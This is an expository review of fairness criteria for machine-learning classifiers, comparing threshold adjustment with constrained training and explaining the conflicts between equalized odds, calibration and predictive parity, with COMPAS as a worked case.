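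Keeping a score does not help if the model is too simple. Woodworth and colleagues also consider a linear model that may use only a few features, in this example just one. The best single feature is group membership, so the model scores everyone in group 1 at 95% and everyone in group 0 at 5%. The score again leaves out the payment record, so adjustment can only produce a constant, with an average squared error of 0.25. A model restricted to the payment record would have an error of 0.09. They conclude from these cases that an accurate predictor that satisfies equalized odds generally requires a fairness condition during training.

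### Constrained training has its own difficulties

Woodworth and colleagues also prove that training under an equalized odds constraint can be intractable. Even when some linear predictor satisfies equalized odds with a low hinge loss, finding any predictor that comes close to it in both respects can take exponential time in the worst case, if a standard assumption about the difficulty of certain logic problems is correct. They therefore propose a weaker condition, equalized correlations, which can be enforced efficiently because it constrains only the covariances between score, group and outcome. For linear predictors trained with squared loss, they prove that adjusting the best unconstrained predictor to meet this condition achieves a loss as low as constrained training does.

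Finite data create another problem. If a sample contains two qualified people from one group and three from the other, the true positive rate can only be 0, 1/2 or 1 in one group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the other. The rates can match only if the model accepts all of these people or none of them. Because measured rates are only estimates, an auditor can only test for a gap of some minimum size α. Woodworth and colleagues propose reporting a violation when the measured gap in either rate exceeds α/2. They prove that this test distinguishes a predictor with no gap from one with a gap of at least α, with probability above 1 − δ, if the number of records n satisfies

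n > 16 log(32/δ) / (α² × P_min).

P_min is the share of the population in the smallest of the four combinations of group and outcome. If qualified members of a minority make up 5% of applicants, and the auditor wants to detect a 10-point gap with 95% confidence, the formula requires about 207,000 records. This guarantee is cautious, and fewer records could be enough. With 25,000 records, the smallest combination would contain about 1,250 people and the standard error of the gap would be at most 2 points, which makes the test reliable enough by the usual normal approximation. But even 25,000 is far more records than a small employer would have.

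A model that meets a fairness condition on its training data may still violate it on new people, and the possible violation grows with the complexity of the family of models. Woodworth and colleagues, who argue against relying on adjustment alone, address this by combining the two methods. They train a model under an approximate constraint on half of the data, then use the other half to adjust its decisions. The adjustment sets only four probabilities, so the amount of data it needs to keep the violation small does not depend on the model's complexity. If training leaves a violation of α, removing it adds at most α to the error rate.

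Zhang and colleagues tried a similar combination on two data sets, exam results and American incomes. They constrained training until the equalized odds gap fell below a limit of between 10 and 20 points, then adjusted the output. The combination did slightly better in some cases, but it generally performed between the two methods used separately. This is weaker than one might hope from the theory, which guarantees only that the combination will be close to the best fair model in the family.

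### How the reductions method works

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) presents the best-known way to build equalized odds into training. It turns the fairness problem into a series of ordinary training problems in which some mistakes are weighted more heavily than others. Any learning algorithm that accepts such weights can be used unchanged.

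The method combines errors and violations into one quantity:

L = error rate + Σ λ_(a,y) × [Pr(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = a, Y = y) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = y)].

The sum runs over each combination of group and outcome. The bracket is the difference between a group's acceptance rate and the overall rate among people with the same outcome. The multiplier λ is the price of that difference. It is positive when the group's rate is too high, and negative when the rate is too low. (The full version also allows for a tolerance.)

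Agarwal and colleagues treat training as a game between two players. One picks classifiers to make L small, and the other sets the penalties for violating the fairness constraints to make L large. In the earlier hiring example, the game would go as follows.

1. All prices start at zero, so the employer trains an ordinary classifier. It accepts 80% of qualified applicants in group 0 and 70% in group 1, and 20% and 30% of unqualified applicants.
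2. The method raises the price of each violation. Suppose the multipliers for qualified applicants become +0.05 in group 0 and −0.05 in group 1, with the signs reversed for unqualified applicants.
3. The method converts prices into weights. Each combination of group and outcome contains a quarter of the applicants, so a multiplier of 0.05 changes the cost of accepting someone by 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. A mistake about anyone in group 1 now counts as 1.2 mistakes, and a mistake about anyone in group 0 counts as 0.8.
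4. The employer trains a new classifier with these weights. If group 1 still has worse error rates, its weights rise further. If the new classifier has overcorrected, they fall.
5. The process stops when neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing its average choice.

The result is the whole collection of classifiers. For each applicant, the employer picks one at random and follows its decision. People who object to lotteries when a finished model is adjusted can therefore object here too, although the random choice matters only for applicants on whom the classifiers disagree. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that tries a grid of penalties and keeps a single classifier. With four groups, equalized odds would require a search in six dimensions, which they consider too much computation.

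Given enough data, the method is guaranteed an error rate close to that of the best fair randomized classifier in the chosen family. This guarantee assumes that the learning algorithm finds the best classifier for any set of weights. Finding it can be intractable, so the hardness result of Woodworth and colleagues still applies. In practice, people use standard algorithms such as logistic regression and hope that the results are close to the best.

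The clearest practical advantage of constraining training over threshold adjustment is that the employer needs to know people's groups only during training. Agarwal and colleagues compared the two methods on four data sets, covering incomes, reoffending, the bar exam and occupations in the Netherlands. Their training method was at least as accurate as adjustment on all four, allowing for statistical uncertainty. Adjustment removed the gaps between groups almost completely but was sometimes less accurate.

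### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt suspected that comparisons of this kind were unfair to adjustment. They identified two errors, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose an ordinary model is 80% accurate and has an error-rate gap of 25 points between groups. Adjusting it to exact equality lowers its accuracy to 76%. A model trained with a fairness constraint is 78% accurate and has a gap of 5 points. A researcher who compares 78% with 76% may conclude that constrained training is better.

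One error is to compare models with different gaps. The constrained model still has a gap of 5 points, while the adjusted model has none. If the researcher adjusts the ordinary model only until its gap is 5 points, its accuracy might be 78.5%. Cruz and Hardt think this error was common because popular software could adjust a model to exact equality but offered no efficient way to adjust it only partway.

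The other error is to compare methods that start from different models. The constrained model may do well because its scores are better, perhaps because it is a more powerful kind of model or had more computing time. Cruz and Hardt check this by "unprocessing" the model, which means setting a separate threshold for each group to maximize accuracy, with no fairness condition. If the constrained model's accuracy rises to 82% after unprocessing, its scores were better than the ordinary model's. The proper test of adjustment is then to adjust those better scores to a gap of 5 points and see whether accuracy falls below 78%.

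Cruz and Hardt tested 20 methods, which used four standard kinds of model, alone or combined with five fairness methods. The fairness methods were both versions of the reductions approach, another in-training method, FairGBM, and two methods that alter the data before training. For each method and task, they trained 50 models with different settings. The five main tasks used American census data to predict people's income, commuting time, public health coverage, employment and whether they had moved house. The main runs compared four racial groups (white, Black, Asian and other). Cruz and Hardt then repeated these runs with only white and Black people and added a medical survey, which brought the total to 11,000 models.

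On each task, they took the most accurate model after unprocessing and adjusted it to every level of tolerance. The adjusted versions matched or beat every other model at every level, within statistical error. The reductions method and FairGBM were the best of the other fairness methods, but the main version of the reductions method took about ten times as long to train as the gradient boosting model it was based on. Adjustment usually took a few seconds once the scores were ready.

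Models trained with fairness methods still produced the most accurate scores on three of the five census tasks. Two of these models used a method that removes correlations with race from the data, and the third used the grid version of the reductions approach. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computing time may be one reason, and they mention other research in which fairness constraints improved learning from mislabelled data. A developer might therefore train some models with fairness methods, pick the model with the most accurate scores, and choose the error-rate gap afterwards.

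The two-group runs are less informative than the main ones. On the tasks about employment and moving house, the most accurate model had a gap of less than 1 point between white and Black people before any adjustment, so a fairness method had almost no gap to reduce. The most accurate income model had a gap of 38 points with four groups and 16 with two.

The study has two larger limits. First, Cruz and Hardt tested only spreadsheet-style tables, on which gradient boosting tends to produce very good scores, and not images or text. Results on the medical survey, which was much smaller than the census data, were too variable to support many conclusions. Second, adjustment used each person's race at the time of the decision, so a lender that cannot obtain or legally use this information cannot apply the winning method.

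### Later comparisons

Some researchers still report better results from constrained training. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) presents a method that adds a penalty for unfairness during training. On a standard data set of American incomes, with men and women as the groups, the method was 83.3% accurate, compared with 80.3% for adjustment. The remaining error-rate gaps were almost equal, at 2.3 and 2.1 points, so Cruz and Hardt's complaint about unequal gaps does not apply, but their complaint about different starting models may. Unprocessing the penalized model and then adjusting its own scores to a gap of 2.3 points would settle the question. If accuracy stayed at 83.3%, that would show that the penalty helped by producing better scores and that adjustment did not reduce accuracy.

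In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) compared eight fairness methods in a different setting, where a company protects people's privacy by training its model on synthetic records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones. A technique called differential privacy adds noise, so that changing one real person's record would hardly affect the output. This noise can make a model less accurate, particularly for small groups. Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested each method with three kinds of model on four data sets, at twelve levels of privacy, and repeated each experiment 20 times.

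Adjustment gave the most consistent trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. One of the two best methods was the version of the 2016 procedure that uses only yes-or-no decisions, even though the counterexample of Woodworth and colleagues applies most strongly to that version. The reductions method kept accuracy high but narrowed the gaps less.

The comparison favoured adjustment in one respect. In the main experiments, Angelozzi and Arcolezi chose the adjustments using real records they had set aside, without privacy protection, whereas the in-training methods used only synthetic records. The main results are therefore less relevant to a company that has no real records to set aside, though Angelozzi and Arcolezi also ran a check using privatized records for the adjustments.

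Small differences in these benchmarks deserve some suspicion. Narla cites a 2019 comparison by Friedler and colleagues in which the results of fairness methods depended on how the researchers split the data into training and test sets. Narla also found that Fairlearn's adjustment tool gave different results in otherwise identical runs because its lottery used new random numbers each time.

### What the score has to get right

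The theory and the experiments are compatible. Hardt and colleagues proved that adjusting a nearly Bayes optimal score is nearly optimal. The counterexamples depend on a model that gives only yes-or-no answers or is too simple to use the relevant features, and Cruz and Hardt's best models had neither limitation. But nobody can check directly whether a score is close to Bayes optimal, so it would be useful to know whether a weaker property is enough to make adjustment nearly optimal.

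*Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) shows that it is. The property is multicalibration. A score is multicalibrated if its stated probabilities are right on average, both within each group and among the people whom other models would accept or reject. The one-feature model in the example above gives everyone in group 1 a 95% chance of repaying. That is correct for the group as a whole but wrong for its members with bad records, whose chance is 67.9%. A simple model based on payment records would reject exactly these people, so the score is not multicalibrated, and a developer could discover the fault from data before adjusting anything.

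Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that if a score is multicalibrated with respect to a family of models, adjusting it gives a classifier as accurate as the best fair model in that family, up to small errors. Learning such a score takes roughly as much data and computation as solving one fairness problem by constrained training. The developer can then reuse the score for many fairness criteria and tolerances, whereas the reductions method must be rerun for each one.

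The new method also works when groups overlap, as race and sex do. Ten overlapping groups can form up to 1,024 combinations, and the original procedure would need a separate threshold for each. The new method needs only ten numbers, one per group, and computes each person's threshold from the groups they belong to.

*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* shows that errors in the score do more damage to the adjusted classifier as the permitted gap between groups shrinks, which may partly explain why accuracy often drops sharply near exact equality. A lender that has a detailed score based on ordinary financial data and is allowed to use group membership has little reason to prefer constrained training. The case for constrained training is stronger for a simple scorecard with a handful of features, because the developer has to choose which features to include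 and no later adjustment can recover the ones left out.

### When group membership is missing, noisy or private

Some organisations have group data for past cases but not for new applicants. They can use the reductions method, or adjust a finished model with estimates of each person's group, as Zhang and colleagues do. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* uses a similar rule, which chooses the decision ŷ with the lowest value of

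r(x, ŷ) + Σ_k g(x, k) × w(ŷ, k).

Here r is the expected loss from the decision for a person with features x, and g is the estimated probability that the person belongs to combination k of group and outcome. The weight w lowers or raises this loss. If qualified people in group 1 are accepted too rarely, the rule lowers the loss for accepting anyone who is likely to be one of them. How much the true error rates can still differ depends on how well multicalibrated the estimates g are.

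Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, propose a simpler method for models that take group membership as an input. They run the model twice for each applicant, once for each possible group, and average the two scores. In the payment-record example, this gives 66% to everyone with a good record and 34% to everyone with a bad one, so a threshold of 50% produces the fair and accurate rule. The method does not guarantee equal error rates on real data. If the model also used the applicant's address, for example, the address could still reveal the group. On three standard data sets, the method reduced the average gap in error rates by up to 45% and changed accuracy by no more than half a point.

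In other cases the organisation has group labels, but some are wrong. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* examines what happens when an employer uses faulty labels to calculate the adjustment but knows each new applicant's true group. In the hiring example, if 20% of the labels in each group are wrong at random, the employer measures true positive rates of 78% and 72% instead of 80% and 70%, because the mistakes mix the groups together. It therefore adjusts too little, and the gap falls from 10 points to about 3.6 instead of to zero. Overall accuracy is 71.8%, compared with 70% under exact equality.

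The adjustment never widens the gap if two conditions hold. First, among people with the same group and outcome, errors in the group labels must be unrelated to the model's decisions. Second, among people with the same outcome, the label error rates in the two groups must add up to no more than 100%, and neither may be 100%. Even random labels would just satisfy the second condition. The first condition is harder to meet. For example, if an employer guesses race from neighbourhood and the model also uses neighbourhood, the label errors may be related to the decisions. Even a moderate violation of this condition can make the adjusted model less fair than the original.

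People may also prefer not to reveal their group. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) uses a survey technique called randomized response, in which each person reports their true group with a known probability, say 80%, and a false one otherwise. No one can be sure of a person's group from their report, but the organisation knows the error rate and can correct for it in the totals. In the hiring example, the noise shrinks every gap to 60% of its true size, so a measured gap of 6 points implies a real gap of 10. If people told the truth only 55% of the time, the measured gap would be 1 point, and an auditor would need far more data to distinguish it from chance.

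Ordinary adjustment can be misleading here because the employer has only the noisy reports even when it makes decisions. Suppose it treats the reports as true and adjusts its decisions until the reported groups have equal error rates, with a true positive rate of 72% in both. The true positive rates in the real groups are then about 74.9% and 69.1%, a gap of nearly 6 points, but the employer would measure no gap.

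A model that ignores the reports when making decisions does not have this problem. Mozannar and colleagues prove that if such a model satisfies equalized odds exactly for the reported groups, it also satisfies them for the real groups. Exact equality can't be achieved with finite data, so they adapt the two-step procedure of Woodworth and colleagues. They train a model on half of the data with the reductions method, then adjust it on the other half with a version of the 2016 procedure that corrects for the noise. They also show how to audit a model when only some people's groups are known.

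## Why do equal error rates conflict with calibration?

Equalizing error rates can make the same prediction mean different things for different groups. After a lender adjusts its decisions to satisfy equalized odds, approved applicants in one group may repay more often than approved applicants in the other. Many users of risk scores want a prediction to mean the same thing for everyone, so they ask for calibration within groups, which requires that among people with the same score, the share with Y = 1 matches that score in every group. The two goals came into open conflict in a dispute about COMPAS in May 2016, five months before Hardt and colleagues' paper appeared.

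### The COMPAS dispute

Northpointe's COMPAS tool rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of over 7,000 people whom police in Broward County, Florida, had arrested during 2013 and 2014. They then looked up which of these people faced new charges within two years. In one of their examples, an 18-year-old Black woman arrested over a child's bicycle and scooter scored 8, while a 41-year-old white man arrested for shoplifting, who had convictions for armed robbery, scored 3. Two years later, she had no new charges and he was in prison for another theft.

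Here Y = 1 means that a person reoffends, so a positive prediction is unfavourable and false positives are the errors that harm defendants. ProPublica counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of higher risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged as higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend (FPR) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
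| Not flagged, among those who reoffended (1 − TPR) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) calculated the base rates from ProPublica's data on 6,150 Black and white defendants. The other figures come from ProPublica's own analysis.

Angwin and colleagues based their charge of bias on the third and fourth rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to receive a higher-risk label, and white reoffenders were more likely to escape it. Northpointe replied with the last row, which shows that a higher-risk label meant about the same for both groups. This is predictive parity: among people who receive a positive prediction, the same share have Y = 1 in every group. Other researchers confirmed that the scores were also roughly calibrated. (Larson, Mattu and colleagues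 (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, at first described the 63% and 59% as the rates at which the algorithm made mistakes, but they are the shares of flagged people who did reoffend.)

ProPublica divided the number of wrongly flagged people by the number who did not reoffend, while Northpointe divided it by the number the score had flagged. Both calculations were correct. Replying to Northpointe, ProPublica conceded that the test might look unbiased to the company's customers, mainly judges, but argued that it looked very different to defendants wrongly classed as future criminals.

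*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing error had left too many reoffenders in the data set, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, because each covers only people with the same outcome, but it does change the shares in the last row. If the correction lowers the odds of reoffending by the same proportion in both groups, those shares fall to about 54% and 50%.

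### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed that the gap in error rates follows from predictive parity and unequal base rates. Let p be a group's base rate, and let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who do reoffend. In a group of N people, the score correctly flags TPR × pN and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p)N. For each person correctly flagged there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly flagged, so

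FPR × (1 − p) = TPR × p × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Dividing by 1 − p gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 defendants, with reoffending rates of 50% in group 0 and 30% in group 1, and a score has a PPV and TPR of 70% in both. In group 0, the score flags 350 of the 500 reoffenders and 150 of the 500 others, a false positive rate of 30%. In group 1, it flags 210 of the 300 reoffenders and 90 of the 700 others, a false positive rate of about 12.9%. Someone who will not reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in group 0, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the same share of reoffenders is flagged.

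A developer can equalize any two of the three rates, and the identity then fixes the gap in the third.

| Rates made equal | Group 0 (PPV, TPR, FPR) | Group 1 (PPV, TPR, FPR) |
|---|---|---|
| PPV and TPR | 70%, 70%, 30% | 70%, 70%, 12.9% |
| TPR and FPR (equalized odds) | 70%, 70%, 30% | 50%, 70%, 30% |
| PPV and FPR | 70%, 30%, 12.9% | 70%, 70%, 12.9% |

The top row shows that predictive parity is compatible with equal true positive rates, so a lender, for whom Y = 1 means repayment, can satisfy both predictive parity and equal opportunity. A court that wants to protect non-reoffenders needs equal false positive rates instead. The bottom row has these, but the score misses 70% of the reoffenders in group 0.

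The identity also fits the Florida figures. With the base rates, PPVs and TPRs in the earlier table, it gives false positive rates of about 44% for Black defendants and 23% for white ones. If, in each group, COMPAS had caught 52% of reoffenders and 59% of flagged people had reoffended, the false positive rates would still have been 38% and 23%. Some of ProPublica's critics thought it had set the cutoff too low and should have counted only scores above 7 as high risk. Chouldechova found that the gaps in error rates persisted at that cutoff too, as they must at any cutoff where predictive parity holds.

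To connect these gaps to punishment, Chouldechova considered a sentencing rule that gives flagged defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. If the two penalties differ by 12 months, Black non-reoffenders serve on average about 2.6 months longer than white non-reoffenders (12 × (0.449 − 0.235)).

Matsui Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ, predictive parity and equalized odds can both hold only in the unusual cases where a decision produces no true positives or no false positives. For example, a tool that flagged only people certain to reoffend would have no false positives, even if it missed most reoffenders.

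### The same conflict for scores

A threshold is not the source of the problem. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People with Y = 1 have the same average score in both groups.
- People with Y = 0 have the same average score in both groups.

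"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" considers three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people with positive outcomes have the same average score in every group, and so do people with negative outcomes. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information predicts every outcome perfectly. This theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement.

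The proof takes a few lines. In a calibrated group, ten people with a score of 30% include three with Y = 1, so their scores add up to three. The same holds at every other score, so the total of all the scores in a group equals the number of people with Y = 1. Let y be the average score of people with Y = 1 and x the average score of people with Y = 0. Dividing the total by the size of the group gives

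p × y + (1 − p) × x = p.

For each base rate, this equation describes a straight line in x and y. If the last two conditions hold, both groups have the same x and y, so that point must lie on both lines. Lines for different base rates cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, where prediction is perfect. For example, if the base rates are 50% and 30% and the average among reoffenders is 70% in both groups, the averages among non-reoffenders must be 30% and 12.9%, the same figures as in the example for flagged defendants.

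Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible but do not guarantee them. If half of each group reoffends, a developer could give everyone a score of 50% and meet all three. But a calibrated score could also be informative in one group and always 50% in the other, and reoffenders would then have a higher average score in the first group.

*Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* (McNamara, 2019) offers a simpler way to see the conflict. A calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's base rate, so average scores must differ between groups by as much as base rates do. Under equalized odds, they differ by less unless prediction is perfect, as the earlier comparison with demographic parity showed.

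One might hope that a little tolerance would remove the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that satisfying the three conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Matsui Smola and Smola give an identity that shows how large the gaps must be. For a calibrated score,

p₁ × (y₀ − y₁) + (1 − p₁) × (x₀ − x₁) = (p₀ − p₁) × [1 − (y₀ − x₀)].

The left side is an average of two gaps between the groups, one among reoffenders and one among non-reoffenders. The right side is the difference in base rates multiplied by 1 − (y₀ − x₀), so it is smaller when the score better separates reoffenders from non-reoffenders in group 0. In the example, y₀ − x₀ is 40 points and the base rates differ by 20 points, so the gaps must average 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. A developer can shift this disparity from non-reoffenders to reoffenders, but can shrink it only by predicting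 better.

These conditions on average scores differ from equalized odds on decisions. Suppose that half the non-reoffenders in group 0 score 20% and the other half 60%, while all those in group 1 score 40%. Both averages are 40%, but a cutoff of 50% flags half the non-reoffenders in group 0 and none in group 1. Decisions can also have equal error rates while the average scores behind them differ. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, Hardt and colleagues could satisfy both error-rate conditions because they did not require calibration.

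### Keeping calibration and one error rate

Without calibration, a score of 60% could mean a 70% risk for one group and a 50% risk for another, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to take race into account when reading the score. Kleinberg and colleagues make this argument, as do Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017), who then ask how much of equalized odds a developer can keep without giving up calibration.

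"On Fairness and Calibration" shows that calibrated scores can also satisfy one condition on errors. The developer can equalize the groups' average scores for non-reoffenders, their average scores for reoffenders, or one weighted combination of the two types of error, but adding a second such condition again requires perfect prediction. Because the developer cannot improve the less accurate score, the paper's method makes the more accurate one worse by replacing it with the group's base rate for a random share of that group. This preserves calibration because the people chosen at random reoffend at the base rate on average.

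Suppose the score in group 0 averages 80% for reoffenders and 20% for non-reoffenders, and the score in group 1 averages 70% and 12.9%. The base rates are again 50% and 30%. To raise the average for non-reoffenders in group 1 to 20%, the developer must withhold a share

(20 − 12.9)/(30 − 12.9) ≈ 42%

of that group's scores. The average for reoffenders in group 1 then falls from 70% to 53%, and the gap between reoffenders in the two groups widens from 10 points to 27. The developer has bought equality on one error with inequality on the other and a less informative score. Nobody in group 0 gets a better prediction.

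If non-reoffenders in group 0 averaged 30%, the developer would have to withhold every score in group 1. If they averaged more than 30%, there would be no solution. Pleiss and colleagues found that there was no solution for COMPAS, because even giving every white defendant the same score would not have raised the average for white non-reoffenders to that of Black non-reoffenders.

The method was feasible on their two other data sets. In predictions of Americans' incomes, it equalized one error rate between men and women but widened the gap in the other. In predictions of heart disease, the weighted sum of error rates was already almost equal between middle-aged and older people, so the predictions had to change little. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a weakened version of both. They also prove that, if nobody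 can improve the original scores, no other calibrated method achieves the chosen equality with fewer errors. A developer could avoid withholding scores at random by spreading the loss of accuracy differently within the group, but could not reduce the loss.

### Calibrated scores with equal error rates on decisions

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, reconcile the two criteria with fewer drawbacks by requiring the score to be calibrated and the decisions made from it to satisfy equalized odds, with the same cutoff for everyone. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues does not rule this out, because the average scores may still differ.

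In the earlier example, the tool that satisfies equalized odds flags 70% of reoffenders and 30% of non-reoffenders in both groups. Of the people it flags, 70% reoffend in group 0 and 50% in group 1. Of the people it doesn't flag, the shares are 30% and 15.5%, respectively. A developer can use these four shares as the scores.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of flagged people | 70% | 50% |
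| Score of everyone else | 30% | 15.5% |
| Reoffenders flagged | 70% | 70% |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 30% | 30% |
| Average score of reoffenders | 58% | 40% |
| Average score of non-reoffenders | 42% | 26% |

Every score is accurate for the people who have it, and a court that flags anyone at 50% or above has equal error rates in the two groups. The disparity now appears in the last two rows.

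This construction works whenever the flagged people in each group reoffend at least as often as the cutoff requires, and the others reoffend less often. For a cutoff c and groups with a low base rate p_L and a high base rate p_H, the shared error rates must satisfy

TPR/FPR ≥ [c/(1 − c)] × [(1 − p_L)/p_L]

(1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR) > [(1 − c)/c] × [p_H/(1 − p_H)].

At a cutoff of 50%, the first inequality requires a TPR at least 2.33 times the FPR, which the example just meets. At 60% the multiple rises to 3.5, so the developer would need a different operating point or better data. Reich and Vijaykumar emphasise that more informative features make the conditions easier to satisfy. In practice, they look for the calibrated score with the smallest squared error that produces the chosen error rates, rather than reducing the score to two values per group. This involves some random changes to people's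 scores.

On COMPAS, with a cutoff of 54%, the method removed the racial gaps in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues had found no solution on the same kind of data because they required equal average scores.

Reich and Vijaykumar also simulated a lender, using a national survey with more than 1,800 features to predict who would be able to pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. The lender approved people with at least about a 90% chance of paying. With the most accurate score, it approved 79.5% of creditworthy applicants with higher education and 66.1% of those without. The adjustment for equal opportunity brought both rates to 72.7% and raised the lender's loss from 0.517 to 0.532. Also requiring calibrated scores did not increase the loss. Leaving sensitive features out of the model instead raised the loss to 0.591 and lowered the approval rates for creditworthy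 applicants to 60.3% and 51.8%.

The method gives up predictive parity. In the table, flagged people have a 70% risk in group 0 and a 50% risk in group 1. The court also receives a coarser score than the developer could have supplied, and would often decide differently with the original. The guarantee covers only the chosen cutoff, so a judge who detained people at 40% could produce unequal error rates. Reich and Vijaykumar can extend the guarantee to a range of cutoffs, but this makes the score less accurate and requires stricter conditions. Their approach therefore suits a bank with a known cutoff better than a court where each judge interprets the score differently.

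### Keeping predictive parity

Some decision makers may prefer to accept unequal error rates so that flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in each group. Calibration alone does not achieve this. Suppose the scores are calibrated and 200 people in each group are flagged for scoring above 50%. In group 0, 100 of them score 60% and 100 score 90%, so 75% reoffend. In group 1, 150 score 60% and 50 score 90%, so 67.5% reoffend.

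Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, show how to choose decisions that restore predictive parity. They use a strict version in which both groups must have the same share of reoffenders among flagged people and the same share among everyone else. Their method finds every pair of shares that both groups can reach, using randomized decisions where necessary, and picks the pair that minimizes the decision maker's loss. It can instead pick the pair that departs least from equalized odds, and they report that the loss is then often close to the lowest possible under predictive parity.

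A calibrated tool's error rates can differ greatly between groups. Suppose that in both groups, 70% of the people the tool flags and 20% of those it doesn't flag reoffend. If 50% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 reoffend overall, the tool must flag 60% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. It then flags 84% of reoffenders in group 0 but only 47% in group 1, and 36% of non-reoffenders in group 0 but only 9% in group 1.

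### Accepting small gaps in several criteria

Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, try to satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together, each within a chosen tolerance. Like Hardt and colleagues, they work with the TPR and FPR that each group can reach. Selection rates and error rates are linear in these two numbers, but PPV is a ratio, which makes the search harder. They therefore fix a target for PPV, say 65%, and require every group to be close to it. This makes the condition linear, so a linear program can find the best rates for that target. They repeat this for a range of targets, then mix thresholds within each group to achieve the best rates while changing as few of the original decisions as possible. On COMPAS and census income data, they report meeting all three criteria approximately,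 with few changed decisions and an almost optimal loss of accuracy.

The value of such a result depends on the tolerance and on how many people the tool flags. Suppose the base rates are 50% in group 0 and 30% in group 1, and a tool flags only 20% of reoffenders in each group, with a PPV of 80% in both. By Chouldechova's identity, the false positive rates are 5% and 2.1%, and the tool flags 12.5% of group 0 and 7.5% of group 1. All three criteria hold to within 5 percentage points, yet non-reoffenders in group 0 are still 2.3 times as likely to be flagged. The relative disparity can be as large as before even when the absolute gaps are small, so it helps to check the ratios as well when setting a tolerance.

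Which criterion is easiest to give up depends partly on who uses the prediction. A bank that automates its decisions never shows applicants or loan officers a score, so it may care little about calibration once the decisions are set. Judges who weigh a score against other evidence need that score to be accurate. These practical differences don't settle which criterion matters more morally. The calculations also assume fixed base rates, although decisions can change people's behaviour and bring base rates closer together.

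### No finite checklist is enough

Matsui Smola and Smola argue in *The Pokémon Theorem* that these conflicts belong to a broader problem. Their main theorem states that if two groups' data differ at all, a model that passes every fairness criterion on a list will fail some other criterion, however long the list. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a model is fair because it passes them all. Unlike the results of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues, the theorem holds even when base rates are equal.

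Here a criterion compares the average of some function of people's features in the two groups. For demographic parity, the function is 1 for people the model accepts and 0 for everyone else. Suppose an auditor checks that equal shares of two groups have credit scores above 600 and above 700. In each group, 20% score above 700 and 30% score between 600 and 700, but those 30% all score 690 in group 0 and 610 in group 1. Both checks pass, but a check at 650 fails because 50% of group 0 and only 20% of group 1 score above it.

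The general proof represents the difference between the groups' data as a vector, δ, in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion corresponds to a direction in that space and holds when δ is at right angles to it. Even if every criterion on a finite list holds, the criterion in δ's own direction must fail, because δ is not zero and so cannot be at right angles to itself.

A well-chosen list of criteria can still detect most of the difference between groups. Matsui Smola and Smola calculated which criteria would capture the most variation in three data sets. In the COMPAS data, the best 2 criteria captured all but a tenth of the squared difference between groups. Capturing the same share took 12 criteria in a standard data set on American incomes and 30 in Californian census data.

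To rule out every hidden difference in the scores, an auditor needs infinitely many conditions, such as equal error rates at every threshold. Matsui Smola and Smola show that these conditions bring back the older conflicts. When base rates differ, only a perfect score can have equal error rates at every threshold and imply the same probability of the outcome in both groups. No score can imply the same probabilities and also have the same distribution in both groups, because the base rates would then have to be equal.

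They also prove an approximate version, in which a calibrated score that meets the best m criteria for equal error rates must have an average error of at most

1 / (√(m + 1) × |p₀ − p₁|).

With base rates 20 points apart and m = 99, this limit is 0.5. A score that gives everyone their group's base rate already meets it. The formula shows how the conflict returns as the list grows, but it is not very informative for a short list.

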